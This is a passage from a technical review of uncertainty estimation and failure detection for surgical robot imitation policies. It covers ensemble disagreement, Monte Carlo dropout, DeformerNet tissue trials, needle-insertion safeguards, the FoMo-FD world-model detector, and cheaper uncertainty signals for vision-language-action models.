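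If "enough" means that performance has levelled off, 64 demonstrations were nearly enough for π₀. But a policy that misses the thread a quarter of the time is not good enough for unsupervised use. The plateau shows only that more data of the same kind stopped helping, and the failures suggest why. With little data, some policies made no coherent attempt at the task, and more demonstrations largely fixed this. Even with the full set, though, the gripper closed in front of the thread or beyond it in 20% to 35% of attempts. These depth errors rose to between 40% and 65% when the team removed the side camera. Wang and colleagues conclude that the cameras limit depth perception and that more demonstrations won't fix it. This uncertainty is irreducible, and a depth camera might help more than another hundred demonstrations.

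How well the robot must perform also depends on who is working with it. When the full π₀ policy assisted a surgeon who was sewing a phantom, it completed 23 of 25 stitches (92%), compared with 75% in the controlled trials. The surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as one would for a human assistant. Two of the five rounds still ended with an error large enough to interrupt the work.

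Trials of only 20 attempts leave considerable doubt about where a curve flattens. A score of 65% in 20 attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%, and a score of 75% with one from 53% to 89%. Wang and colleagues attribute the small dips in their curves to chance for this reason. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy succeeds at least 95% of the time requires 59 successes in a row, by the same arithmetic that set the minimum number of reward samples. A team would have to repeat this test for each dataset size, and each attempt on tissue may use up a specimen.

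Judging policies from recordings would take less work than testing them on a robot, but *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) gives further reason to distrust this approach. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a pick-and-place task, using the same type of arm as the suture study, and compared their errors on held-back demonstrations with their success in 930 robot trials. More demonstrations improved success, with diminishing returns. One kind of policy, ACT, succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts with 12 demonstrations and 37 of 40 with 100. Error on held-back demonstrations fell as success rose, but it predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did, and it did not predict which of the policies trained on the same data would do better.

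The policy with the lowest error on held-back demonstrations in Cowling's study succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In nearly all the others, the arm never left its resting position. No set of demonstrations could have exposed that fault, because the person eventually moved in every recording. When the arm did start in SmolVLA's attempts, held-back error was a good guide to success. Recordings can therefore test how well a robot handles situations that demonstrators got into, but not those that only the robot gets into.

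In simulated manipulation tasks, *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) found that success did not rise steadily with more demonstrations for many combinations of policy and task, and in some cases it fell. One explanation it offers is that larger datasets contain more varied ways of doing the same thing, which does not necessarily make learning easier. *DISEIL* (2026) describes performance as following the range of situations that the demonstrations cover, with little gain from adding more demonstrations of situations already covered. A plateau in success may therefore mean only that the demonstrator has been repeating the same few cases. For example, success could level off after fifty recordings of healthy gallbladders even though the robot had never been shown an inflamed one.

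Wang and colleagues' results include a small example of this. They recorded all 160 demonstrations on a blue surgical drape. When they removed the drape, leaving the table and its clutter in view, π₀ fell from 75% to 50% and Diffusion Policy from 65% to 10%, usually without making a coherent attempt to reach the thread. The curves measured on the drape gave no sign of this difference between the two.

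## Measuring uncertainty by the disagreement of several models

Wang and colleagues learned how the missing drape affected their policies by running the robot without it. During an operation, the robot would have to detect such a change itself. A single policy outputs a movement for any image, so it gives little indication that something has changed. With several policies, the robot can compare their outputs. An *ensemble* is a group of models trained for the same task, and the spread of their outputs serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

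### Why models agree on familiar inputs

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the outputs fit the training data. Many different sets of weights fit about equally well, and the random start helps determine which set training reaches. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes a landscape in which height stands for error. Networks that start in different places descend into different valleys with high ridges between them. The valley floors are similarly low, but the networks that reach them compute different functions.

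Suppose five networks learn how far to lift a flap of tissue, and all the flaps in the training data are 2 to 4 cm wide. For a 3 cm flap, the networks output similar answers, say about 15 mm, because training counted other answers as errors. Training never corrected their answers for an 8 cm flap, so one network may continue the trend and output 40 mm, another may level off at 20 mm, and a third may turn back down to 10 mm. This wide spread shows that the training data don't determine the answer.

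Ensembles commonly use five networks, and adding more brings diminishing returns. Training time, memory and computation all grow in proportion to the number of networks. Gillis and Trappenberg report that in benchmark comparisons, ensembles have repeatedly flagged unfamiliar inputs better than most methods that need fewer computing resources, though their apparent advantage shrinks once the individual networks' confidence is well calibrated.

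The method is not guaranteed to work, however. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble never compares a new input with the training inputs. It detects an unfamiliar input only if its members happen to respond to it differently, which a team has to check by experiment. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026) uses an ensemble to decide when a chemistry robot should switch policies, on the explicit hypothesis that disagreement grows in proportion to error as the robot moves away from the expert's examples.

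### When all the models are wrong together

A short calculation shows what disagreement leaves out. If N models predict movements pᵢ, their average is p̄, and the right movement is p\*, then

(1/N) Σ (pᵢ − p\*)² = (p̄ − p\*)² + (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The left side is the models' average squared error. The first term on the right is the error they share, and the second is their disagreement. The robot can calculate only the disagreement, because the other terms require the correct answer. If five models output 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 mm, their disagreement is 0.4 mm², whatever the correct movement is. Their average squared error is also 0.4 mm² if the correct movement is 5 mm, but it is 49.4 mm² if the correct movement is 12 mm.

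Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show how models can come to share an error. They trained an ensemble of networks on data from a curve that oscillates steeply at one end. Because training favours simple functions, the networks smoothed over the oscillations in much the same way, so they disagreed little where their predictions were wrong.

Disagreement among members trained on one dataset also measures only how much the answer depends on the random start, not how much it would change with a different dataset. To measure both effects, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 fresh datasets from the same source and trained networks from 10 random starts on each. The predictions varied more than an ordinary ensemble had indicated. Giving each member a different random resample of a single dataset still underestimated the variation. For safety-critical uses, the researchers advise treating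 such estimates as a lower bound on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove, and checking separately for shared bias. For example, five policies trained on one surgeon's recordings would probably all reproduce that surgeon's habits and agree about them.

Sometimes the models in an ensemble barely disagree. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied graph neural networks, which process data arranged as linked points. Independently trained networks had different weights but made nearly the same predictions, even on data unlike their training data, where their errors grew. The paper calls this "epistemic collapse".

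A related problem has appeared in learning from demonstration. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) used an ensemble to reward a policy for staying close to the expert's examples and penalize it when disagreement passed a threshold. For one type of policy, disagreement often stayed below the threshold, so nearly everything the policy did earned a reward. A surgical robot that relied on such an ensemble to decide when to ask for help would rarely ask.

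Developers can look for shared errors before deployment if they have test cases with known answers. For networks that sort images into classes, *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) measures how often two members give the same wrong answer. Five members form ten pairs, so three test images allow 30 comparisons. If the two members give the same wrong answer in 12 of them, the "average wrong agreement" is 0.4. To apply this measure to a robot's continuous movements, a team would first have to decide how close two predictions must be to count as the same.

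### Monte Carlo dropout and other shortcuts

*Monte Carlo dropout* gets a spread of answers from a single network. Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each step, so that no unit relies too heavily on particular others. Ordinarily all the units are on after training, but Monte Carlo dropout continues the random switching during use. The computer passes the same input through the network perhaps 100 times, with different units off each time, and treats the outputs like those of an ensemble.

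Dropout requires one training run instead of five, but the thinned networks are all variations on one trained network and stay near the same minimum of the error function. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, they therefore tend to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data. The spread of their predictions also depends on the fraction of units switched off, so an engineer can make a network look more uncertain by changing that setting.

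Switching off units only in the last layer takes even less computation, because the earlier layers need to run only once per input. But it recovers only part of the benefit, since it ignores uncertainty in the earlier layers' description of the scene. If those layers represent an unfamiliar piece of tissue incorrectly, all 100 passes start from the same error. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights have a similar weakness. Gillis and Trappenberg cite evidence that the members of one such design, BatchEnsemble, behave almost like a single model.

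A group at Leipzig University's centre for computer-assisted surgery did without a second set of answers. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, took the numbers by which one trained policy represents a scene internally, z, and compared them with the corresponding numbers for its training scenes, Z. Their score is

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

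Here k is the similarity between two scenes, which falls from 1 towards 0 as they grow further apart, K holds the similarities among the training scenes, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. With one training scene, the score reduces to 1 − k²/(1 + λ), close to 0 at that scene and close to 1 far from it.

In simulated household tasks, the score worked about as well as the disagreement between two policies for predicting which tasks would fail and deciding when to hand over to a stronger policy. One version was up to about 50 times faster to calculate. The score measures unfamiliarity directly, unlike an ensemble, but a policy may still handle an unfamiliar scene well. The method works only if the policy represents unfamiliar scenes differently from familiar ones.

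### Five copies of DeformerNet

The Utah robot that pulled flaps of chicken and beef into shape used a full ensemble. Each of its five members was a copy of DeformerNet, a network that Kuntz and others had developed earlier for reshaping soft objects. DeformerNet takes as input the tissue's current surface, the surface it should have, and the point where the gripper holds it. Both surfaces are *point clouds*, sets of positions in three dimensions. For the current surface, an image-segmentation program starts from a point marked on the tissue and picks out the tissue in the camera's colour picture. Depth readings then give the position of each selected pixel.

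The network outputs a single gripper movement, consisting of a shift p and a turn R. After the robot moves, the camera records the new surface and the network predicts again. The cycle ends when the predicted shift is nearly zero, and comparing the final shape with the target then shows whether the task succeeded. To make sure each target was achievable, a person first teleoperated the robot to move the tissue into that shape, then returned it to its starting shape.

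All five copies of the model learned from the same 11,566 manipulations of a simulated soft box, with another 1,285 held back for testing. The copies differed only in their random initial weights. Any mistake in how the simulator stretches the box would therefore have affected all five, and their disagreement might not have revealed it.

To obtain one shift for the robot to carry out, Thompson and colleagues averaged the five predictions. Their measure of disagreement about position is the average squared distance from that mean, p̂:

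D(position) = (1/N) Σ ‖pᵢ − p̂‖²

Turns are harder to average. A computer represents each turn as a 3 × 3 matrix, and averaging matrices entry by entry usually gives something that is no longer a pure turn. The average of no turn and a quarter turn, for instance, rotates an object by 45° but also shrinks it by 29% in the plane of the turn. The software therefore replaces the average with the nearest true rotation, R̂. It splits the average into factors U, D and Vᵀ, a step called singular value decomposition, and multiplies U by Vᵀ. Disagreement about rotation is then the average angle between each model's turn and R̂:

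D(rotation) = (1/N) Σ arccos[ (Tr(RᵢᵀR̂) − 1) / 2 ]

The product RᵢᵀR̂ is the extra turn needed to get from one orientation to the other. Tr adds the entries on the product's diagonal, and the arccosine converts that sum into an angle, called the *geodesic distance*. If the two turns are identical, the product is the identity matrix, the sum is 3 and the angle is 0. Without the transpose, marked ᵀ, two identical 30° turns would appear to be 60° apart.

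### The change in disagreement

Thompson and colleagues tested whether a robot should ask for help whenever disagreement is high, using 30 trials on ex vivo chicken muscle that included both familiar and unfamiliar cases. The amount of disagreement hardly distinguished successful trials from failed ones, but the change in disagreement after the first movement distinguished them much better.

They measured the separation with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)], which is 0 when two distributions P and Q are identical and grows as they overlap less. The divergence was 0.357 for position and 0.507 for rotation using raw disagreement, and 3.107 and 4.078 using the change after the first movement.

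These divergences can be interpreted by treating success and failure as two bell curves of equal width, for which the divergence is half the square of the gap between them in standard deviations. The raw values would then put success and failure 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between them would misjudge about a third of trials. The changes would put them 2.5 to 2.9 standard deviations apart, reducing the misjudged share to about a tenth. This is only a rough guide because the real distributions need not be bell curves. The comparison is also uneven, because the raw values came from throughout each trial and the changes only from its start.

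The difference is probably because raw disagreement depends partly on how far the tissue has to move. Five predictions of a 30 mm movement will usually differ by more than five predictions of a 2 mm movement, whether or not the tissue is familiar. Measuring the change in disagreement compares each trial with its own starting point. A good first movement brings the tissue closer to the target, so the remaining movement is smaller and the predictions differ less. If the first movement doesn't help, the disagreement is less likely to shrink.

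The robot therefore asks for help when disagreement does not fall enough. It continues if the change is −0.310 or lower for position, or −0.487 or lower for rotation. Thompson and colleagues chose these thresholds from the 30 trials by weighing missed failures against false alarms. If position disagreement starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5, the change is −0.4 and the robot continues. If it falls only to 0.8, the robot asks for help. As the formula stands, the robot also has to ask for help when the models closely agree from the start, however good the prediction is. For example, position disagreement that starts at 0.2 can't fall by 0.310, because disagreement can't go below zero.

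The rule also cannot operate until the robot has moved the tissue once. That is harmless with a loose flap of chicken, but if scar tissue held the flap to a blood vessel, the first pull could tear the vessel. After that first check, the robot in the one-armed trials had no test for trouble that developed later. A follow-up study, *Agreement Volatility* (Thompson, Jordan and colleagues, 2025), introduced another measure for deciding both when to hand over control and when to take it back.

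The Utah group had also planned to compare the ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout. They trained versions of DeformerNet with dropout in the last layer, at rates of 25%, 50% and 75%, and used 100 passes for each prediction. They abandoned dropout after the policy failed in all 10 familiar trials on the robot, whereas the ensemble had succeeded in all 20 of its own. The ensemble was clearly the better policy, but this result is weak evidence of which method's spread better predicts failure. The group also used the average of the 100 passes to control the robot's movement, and they reported no test of the obvious alternative, in which an ordinary network moves the robot and the dropout passes only estimate uncertainty.

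### Forty trials on chicken and beef

With the thresholds fixed, the group ran 20 new trials on ex vivo chicken muscle and 20 on ex vivo bovine tissue. When the robot asked for help, a person finished the task by teleoperation. The table gives the results for the position-based rule.

| Tissue | Correct requests | Missed failures | False alarms | Correct solo runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
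| Beef | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Both | 19 | 2 | 4 | 15 |

The rule was right in 34 of the 40 trials, or 85%. It did at least as well on beef, which was not used to set the threshold, as on chicken. Rotation had shown the wider separation in the earlier 30 trials, but the rule based on it also missed two failures and raised eight false alarms. When the robot asked for help if either measure crossed its threshold, it missed only one failure and raised nine false alarms.

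Thompson and colleagues report that success rose from 47.5% to 95%. The lower figure is for DeformerNet working alone, which would have completed 19 of the 40 tasks. The higher figure counts 38 completed tasks, 15 by the robot and 23 by the person, who was called in for more than half the trials. The increase came from the person's help rather than from any improvement in the robot's own skill, and the robot completed four fewer tasks by itself than it could have.

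Asking for help in every trial would presumably have brought success close to 100%, so the 95% success rate is hard to interpret without the number of requests. A fairer comparison is with a robot that asks for help in 23 trials chosen at random. On average, it would catch 12 of the 21 failures and miss nine, succeeding in about 78% of trials. The disagreement signal accounts for the difference between 78% and 95%.

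The paper also states that the position rule allowed autonomous manipulation in about 78.9% of trials. That percentage is based only on the 19 trials in which the task was within the robot's ability, and the robot was left to work alone in 15 of them. It worked alone and succeeded in 37.5% of all 40 trials.

The robot missed two of 21 failures, so its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 30%. The share of requests that are false alarms also depends on how often the robot would fail on its own, which was more than half the time in these trials. If it failed in only 5 of every 100 operations, the same error rates would produce four or five correct requests and about 20 false alarms, and a surgeon might soon stop taking the requests seriously.

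The group then tried the same thresholds on a two-arm task. A person teleoperated the left arm throughout, while the ensemble controlled the right arm and could ask the person to take it over. Across 10 trials, the position rule led to seven requests when only one was necessary. The rotation rule led to one request, which was necessary. Every task ended in success, but there was only one failure to catch, too few to estimate reliably how often either rule would miss one. The position rule raised more false alarms than the rotation rule, though it had raised fewer with one arm. Thompson and colleagues conclude that the position threshold would need recalibrating for this task. A hospital would have no obvious way to know in advance which threshold would carry over to a new procedure.

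### A needle-insertion policy in simulation

*Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied an ensemble to a different kind of policy, entirely in simulation. A da Vinci arm holding a needle had to find the entry point on a suturing phantom and push the needle in. The roughly 100 training examples came from a program that knew the exact positions of the needle and the entry point, but the policies received only the endoscope image and the arm's own position.

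Each member of the ensemble was a *diffusion policy*. During training, the computer adds random noise to the demonstrated movements, and the network learns to predict the noise so that it can be removed. In use, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it over 100 rounds, guided by what the robot senses, leaving a sequence of eight small movements. The robot carries out four of them and then plans again. In the run illustrated in the study, the ensemble had four members, and the robot followed the average of their sequences. The measure of uncertainty was the largest entry in the covariance matrix, which describes how the predictions vary.

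A *likelihood-ratio test* converts that number into a decision. Empleo and colleagues first ran the policy in familiar scenes, recorded the uncertainty, and described it with a bell curve whose width they could scale. During a task, the test divides the likelihood of the new value under this curve by its likelihood under the best-fitting alternative. A low ratio means the value does not fit the familiar ones. In the simplest version, where the alternative curve has the same width but can be centred anywhere, the test flags any value more than 1.96 standard deviations from the familiar average.

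The significance level was 0.05, so if the curve is accurate, about 5% of familiar steps will trigger a flag. Over 70 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 97%. That chance is lower when successive steps resemble each other, as they do here, and a wider curve would also reduce it. But a robot that handed over control at the first flag could still interrupt many runs that were going well.

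| Disturbance | Runs | What the uncertainty did |
|---|---|---|
| Needle dropped at step 8 | 12 | Passed the limit at step 30 |
| Camera moved to a poor angle | 8 | Stayed high through most of the run |
| Phantom moved before insertion | 9 | Rose for some moves but not others |
| Phantom moved after insertion | 27 | Passed the limit at around step 70, after the move |

The robot continued the stitch for 22 steps after the needle fell. Empleo and colleagues suggest that the image had hardly changed, because the phantom or the instrument mostly hid the needle. An ensemble can respond only to changes in its inputs. The delay may have been longer in a typical run, because the detector used the highest uncertainty from any of the 12 runs.

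When the phantom moved before insertion, the low uncertainty was often appropriate. The training examples included many phantom positions, so the new scene looked like another starting position, and the policy steered towards the new entry point.

In all four experiments, the researchers displayed the detector's verdict but let the policy continue without a surgeon taking over. They describe the policy trying to correct itself even when uncertainty was high, but they do not count how many flagged runs would have succeeded. The study therefore shows that disagreement rises in strange scenes, but it does not give rates of missed failures or false alarms. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) argues more broadly that disagreement among surgical policies is only an indirect signal of failure and may not reliably show when a task is going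 wrong.

Empleo and colleagues added a second safeguard that does not depend on uncertainty. A *control barrier function* keeps the needle tip inside an ellipsoid around the stitch, so that the robot cannot pull the needle out violently and tear the tissue. The function is

h = 1 − (x²/a² + y²/b² + z²/c²)

where x, y and z are the tip's distances from the centre along the three axes, and a, b and c are the ellipsoid's half-lengths. It equals 1 at the centre and 0 at the surface. The controller limits outward speed in proportion to h. If the half-length is 10 mm, h is 0.75 when the tip is 5 mm out and 0.19 at 9 mm, so the permitted speed drops by about three quarters between those points.

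Such a limit would still work if every model agreed on the same dangerous movement, which an ensemble cannot detect. However, the researchers tested it only offline, on a recorded path of the needle tip. Their simulator could run the control loop at most once a second, whereas a dVRK accepts at least 100 commands a second. On a real robot, the guarantee would also depend on the arm closely following its commanded speed, and slack in the cables that drive da Vinci instruments makes that harder. Someone would also have to place the ellipsoid correctly for each wound.

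### When several movements are equally good

If an instrument can pass an obstacle on either side, some demonstrators will go left and others right. Both choices are correct, but an ensemble may treat the difference as uncertainty. Keller and colleagues class such variation as aleatoric, the usual term for irreducible uncertainty, so more teaching would not stop a robot from asking for help because of it.

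When demonstrations take different routes around an obstacle, whether the models disagree depends on the type of policy. A network that outputs one movement and is trained to minimise squared error learns the average of the demonstrations. If half of them go 10 mm left and half go 10 mm right, all five models will learn to go straight ahead. Because they agree, the robot will not ask for help, and the instrument will hit the obstacle. A diffusion policy can learn both routes and choose one at random each time. Five perfectly trained copies, each choosing once, will all pick the same side only one time in 16. The other 15 times, they will disagree although each has chosen a good route, which can cause a false alarm. If three go left and two go right, their average is 2 mm to the left, and a robot that carries out the average, as Empleo and colleagues' robot did, will again hit the obstacle.

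The total variance of an ensemble's predictions has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each model + variance between the models' averages

In the example with five diffusion policies, all the variance lies within the models, because each model's movements would average zero over many choices. Only variance between the models suggests a lack of knowledge. Taking one movement from each model mixes the two kinds of variance, and separating them requires many samples from every model. With five models, 20 samples each and 100 rounds of noise removal per sample, a single decision would take 10,000 runs of a network. Empleo and colleagues warn that this much sampling may be impractical.

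An alternative compares the models' whole distributions of possible movements. Keller and colleagues describe one such measure, velocity-field disagreement, which Römer and others developed for policies closely related to diffusion policies. In simulated household tasks, it tracked success more closely than six other uncertainty scores, though it still requires at least two trained policies.

The Utah study assumes that the five predictions cluster around one answer, and Thompson and colleagues list removing that assumption as future work. The assumption may well fail for soft tissue, because a camera sees only part of the surface, and two different pulls could make that part look the same.

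In suturing, an instrument can approach the entry point along many paths but has to pierce the tissue at one place, so demonstrations spread out early in the movement and come together at the end. Empleo and colleagues note that the early spread could reflect either free choice or ignorance. A 5 mm difference between models may be harmless in mid-air, but a 1 mm difference at the tissue could spoil the stitch. If a team sets one limit on disagreement for the whole movement, the harmless early spread will raise it, and the robot will be least likely to ask for help when the needle goes in.

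## Detecting failure from what the robot observes

A policy can keep producing steady, confident movements while the needle slips in the robot's gripper. In a simulated test by a group at Georgia Tech and Emory University, the needle slipped during 20 pickups. A detector based on disagreement among three policies raised no alarm during these pickups, but one that checked whether the scene was changing as it does in a successful run raised an alarm in all 20.

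### Learning how a successful run unfolds

The group describes this detector, FoMo-FD, in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. It uses a *world model*, a network that learns how the camera's view changes as the robot moves. The group trained this network only on successful demonstrations, so the detector needs no examples of failure.

A general-purpose image network extracts features from each camera image, and another network compresses them to 2,048 numbers. The world model takes these numbers for four successive images, along with the robot's next four commanded movements. It predicts which features the camera could plausibly record at the end of those movements, about 0.4 seconds ahead on the real robot.

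Tissue can respond to the same pull in several acceptable ways, so the model has to learn a range of outcomes. It does this by *flow matching*, a relative of the diffusion method. During training, the computer blends a real outcome x₁ with random noise x₀:

x(τ) = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁

The network takes the blend as input and learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀, which points from the noise to the outcome. After training, a computer can start from fresh noise and follow the predicted velocities to a plausible outcome.

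FoMo-FD runs this process backwards. It starts from the features that the camera recorded and follows the velocities back to τ = 0. The failure score is the squared distance between where it ends up and the centre of the noise. For an outcome that fits the model perfectly, the result should look like 2,048 ordinary random numbers, whose squares add up to about 2,048. An outcome that does not follow from the earlier images and the commands should end up further out. The robot raises an alarm when the score passes a limit. The group set this limit for each task from 19 successful runs, using conformal prediction, a method of turning recorded scores into a limit.

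The backwards step accounts for most of the detector's success. When the group used the same world model to predict a single outcome and scored the distance from it, the wrist camera's detection rate fell from 95.6% to 19.7%, probably because harmless variation also raises this score. Scoring the spread of 16 predicted outcomes, which measures the forecast's uncertainty but doesn't account for what happened next, detected 4.1% of failures.

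### Twenty kinds of failure

The group tested FoMo-FD on two simulated tasks and on two tasks that a real dVRK performed with synthetic tissue. One operator had recorded 250 demonstrations for each simulated task and 100 for each real one. The tests covered 20 kinds of failure, including dropped needles, misaligned rings, tissue that would not move, blood on the lens and a frozen camera.

| Task | Setting | Detected, wrist camera | Detected, fixed camera | False alarms, wrist | False alarms, fixed |
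|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle pickup | Simulation | 118 of 120 | 52 of 120 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Ring over post | Simulation | 112 of 120 | 33 of 120 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Tissue retraction | dVRK | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Shunt insertion | dVRK | 37 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| All | | 95.6% | 46.2% | 2.5% | 0% |

The wrist camera sits close to the instrument tip, where most of the failures are visible. Da Vinci instruments don't have wrist cameras, and the surgeon sees through a separate endoscope. So how well FoMo-FD would work in an operation depends heavily on whether the endoscope's view is more like the wrist camera's or the fixed camera's.

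The researchers caused 230 of the 320 failures, for example by opening the gripper or restraining the tissue. Using the wrist camera, FoMo-FD detected 98.7% of these, but only 87.8% of the 90 failures that the policy produced on its own. The second figure is a better guide to performance in practice. FoMo-FD did worst on rings that the robot had lined up badly with the post, detecting 13 of 20.

The group ran several other detectors on the same recordings. These are the results for the wrist camera, or for the policy's movements for detectors that use no images.

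| What the detector checks | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD: whether the scene changes as expected | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| The same, without the robot's commands | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| Whether the image is unfamiliar (logpZO) | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Whether the image is unfamiliar (random network distillation) | 42.2% | 2.5% |
| Whether disagreement among three policies changes | 32.2% | 2.5% |
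| How widely one policy's possible movements spread | 29.4% | 0% |
| Whether a general vision-language model sees a failure in the video | 17.8% | 16.2% |

The frozen-camera failures show why the commands help. Each frozen image looks normal, so logpZO caught only one of ten such failures and the ensemble caught none. FoMo-FD caught nine, because the image stayed still while the robot was being commanded to move. Without the commands, it caught two. The group points out that a simple dedicated check could also catch a frozen camera.

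The ensemble did much better on failures that led the policies to react differently, catching 19 of 20 dropped needles. It differed from the Utah method in having three members instead of five and monitoring a different kind of policy. FoMo-FD's developers adapted and ran all the competing methods. Their headline figures come from one training run. Over four runs with different random starts, FoMo-FD averaged 93.4% detection with 4.7% false alarms using the wrist camera. With the fixed camera, it had no clear advantage. When the developers chose limits afterwards to allow 5% false alarms, it detected 48.8% of failures, compared with 52.8% for logpZO and 54.1% for the spread of one policy's movements.

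Using the wrist camera, FoMo-FD raised the alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began, including computing time. It took 0.07 seconds to detect blood on the lens and 3.44 seconds to detect an unusual starting position. A one-second delay is acceptable for a dropped needle, which the robot or a surgeon can pick up again. But because FoMo-FD detects a failure only after it has started, the alarm may come too late for a tear.

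FoMo-FD can also miss a run that is unusual from the start. It checks whether the latest image follows from the previous ones, and an unusual starting position can lead smoothly to an unusual next position. With the fixed camera, it detected only 3 of 20 unusual starts in the needle task, while logpZO, which evaluates each image separately, detected 19.

### Deciding when to look again

Many newer policies plan a *chunk* of movements, carry out a fixed number of them without consulting the camera, and then plan again. If tissue slips partway through, the robot keeps following a plan made before the slip. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot shorten the chunk when the later movements look unreliable.

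They used π₀.₅, a successor to π₀ that generates movements by flow matching. Its starting noise fully determines the plan for a given scene. The robot therefore generates two plans, A⁽¹⁾ and A⁽²⁾, from nearly identical noise, and measures how far apart they are at each future step i:

δᵢ = ‖Aᵢ⁽¹⁾ − Aᵢ⁽²⁾‖

The robot carries out the first plan but stops before the first step where the distance δᵢ passes a fixed limit or rises sharply from the previous step. If the distances are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.08, and the largest allowed rise is threefold, the robot makes three movements and then looks again. The large network that interprets the images runs only once, so the second plan adds little computation.

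The robot never uses this signal to call a person. Su and colleagues tested it on a soft phantom, using two robot arms fitted with dVRK instruments and a policy trained on 480 demonstrations. One task was to pick up a needle and pass it between the arms, and the second was to lift a marked piece of tissue and cut it off. Over 20 trials each, success rose from 55% to 60% with the needle and from 55% to 80% with the tissue. Even the larger gain is only from 11 successes to 16, and chance would produce a gap at least that large in about one comparison in six if the method made no difference.

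Part of the gain probably comes just from looking more often. In a separate set of ten runs per method, the robot completed the cut in 40% of runs when it always carried out the longest permitted chunk, 60% with the best fixed length, and 70% with a variable length. In one trial, it averaged 24 movements per chunk while lifting and 17 while cutting, so the plans diverged sooner during delicate contact. The study measured how often the robot finished the task, not how often the signal missed failures or raised false alarms.

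A robot could ask for help if its plans kept diverging after several new observations. But Su and colleagues note that plans may diverge because the scene is unfamiliar or because several movements would work. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) proposes measuring only the ambiguity around the movement the policy is generating, rather than the variety of all the movements it could generate. The paper calculates this ambiguity from how strongly neighbouring paths converge on their way from noise to movement.

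### Uncertainty in general-purpose policies

π₀.₅ is a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Training five such networks from scratch would be extremely expensive, so several groups in 2026 looked for cheaper signals of uncertainty. They tested them mainly on household tasks.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, needed only two copies, which they made by giving one pretrained policy further training twice, with the data in a different order each time. Velocity-field disagreement compares the two copies at the same intermediate points x(s) on the way from noise to a finished movement:

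score = average of [s / (1 − s)] · ‖v₁(x(s)) − v₂(x(s))‖²

Here v₁ and v₂ are the velocities that the two copies output, and s runs from 0 at pure noise towards 1 at the finished movement. If both copies have learned the same set of routes round an obstacle, their velocities at any shared point will match even when their finished movements differ. The score therefore avoids the false alarms that a choice of routes can cause in an ordinary ensemble.

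The score had a *balanced accuracy* of 72%, averaged over simulated tasks and a real arm handling bowls and a toy brick. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successful runs not flagged. The score did not flag 81% of successful runs, which implies that it flagged roughly 63% of failures. Two detectors of unfamiliar images left only 58% and 54% of successful runs unflagged, because they react to new backgrounds that a policy can often handle.

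More computation improved accuracy modestly. On the real arm, a reduced calculation with two copies added 32 milliseconds to each decision and reached a balanced accuracy of 70%. The standard version with two copies added 89 milliseconds and reached 73%, while four copies added 251 milliseconds and reached 78%.

Small random changes to one policy's weights might replace separately trained copies, avoiding the extra training. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared π₀.₅ with four altered versions of itself, giving all five the same starting noise. They measured failure detection by *AUROC*, the probability that a failed run gets a higher uncertainty score than a successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across 12 sets of simulated tasks, the altered versions averaged 0.866, compared with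 0.814 for generating several movements from one unaltered policy.

The robot has to run the policy five times for each decision, and the size of the changes to the policy has to be chosen carefully. On a real arm that picked up cups, Lee and Har's best setting gave an AUROC of 0.75 in preliminary tests, while changes three times as large gave 0.40, worse than guessing. They used ten failed runs to help choose the setting, so the method did need some examples of failure. When they replaced the green cup used in training with a black one, a detector of unfamiliar images did better (0.948) than the altered policies (0.862), so unfamiliarity was a good guide to failure in this test of one task and one obvious change.

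The cheapest method uses calculations that a flow-matching policy makes anyway. If only one movement is possible, every path from noise to movement is a straight line at constant speed. If several are possible, the path may bend as the target it is heading for shifts. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, measured this over the first p steps as

accel = p · Σ‖vₜ − vₜ₋₁‖ / Σ‖vₜ‖

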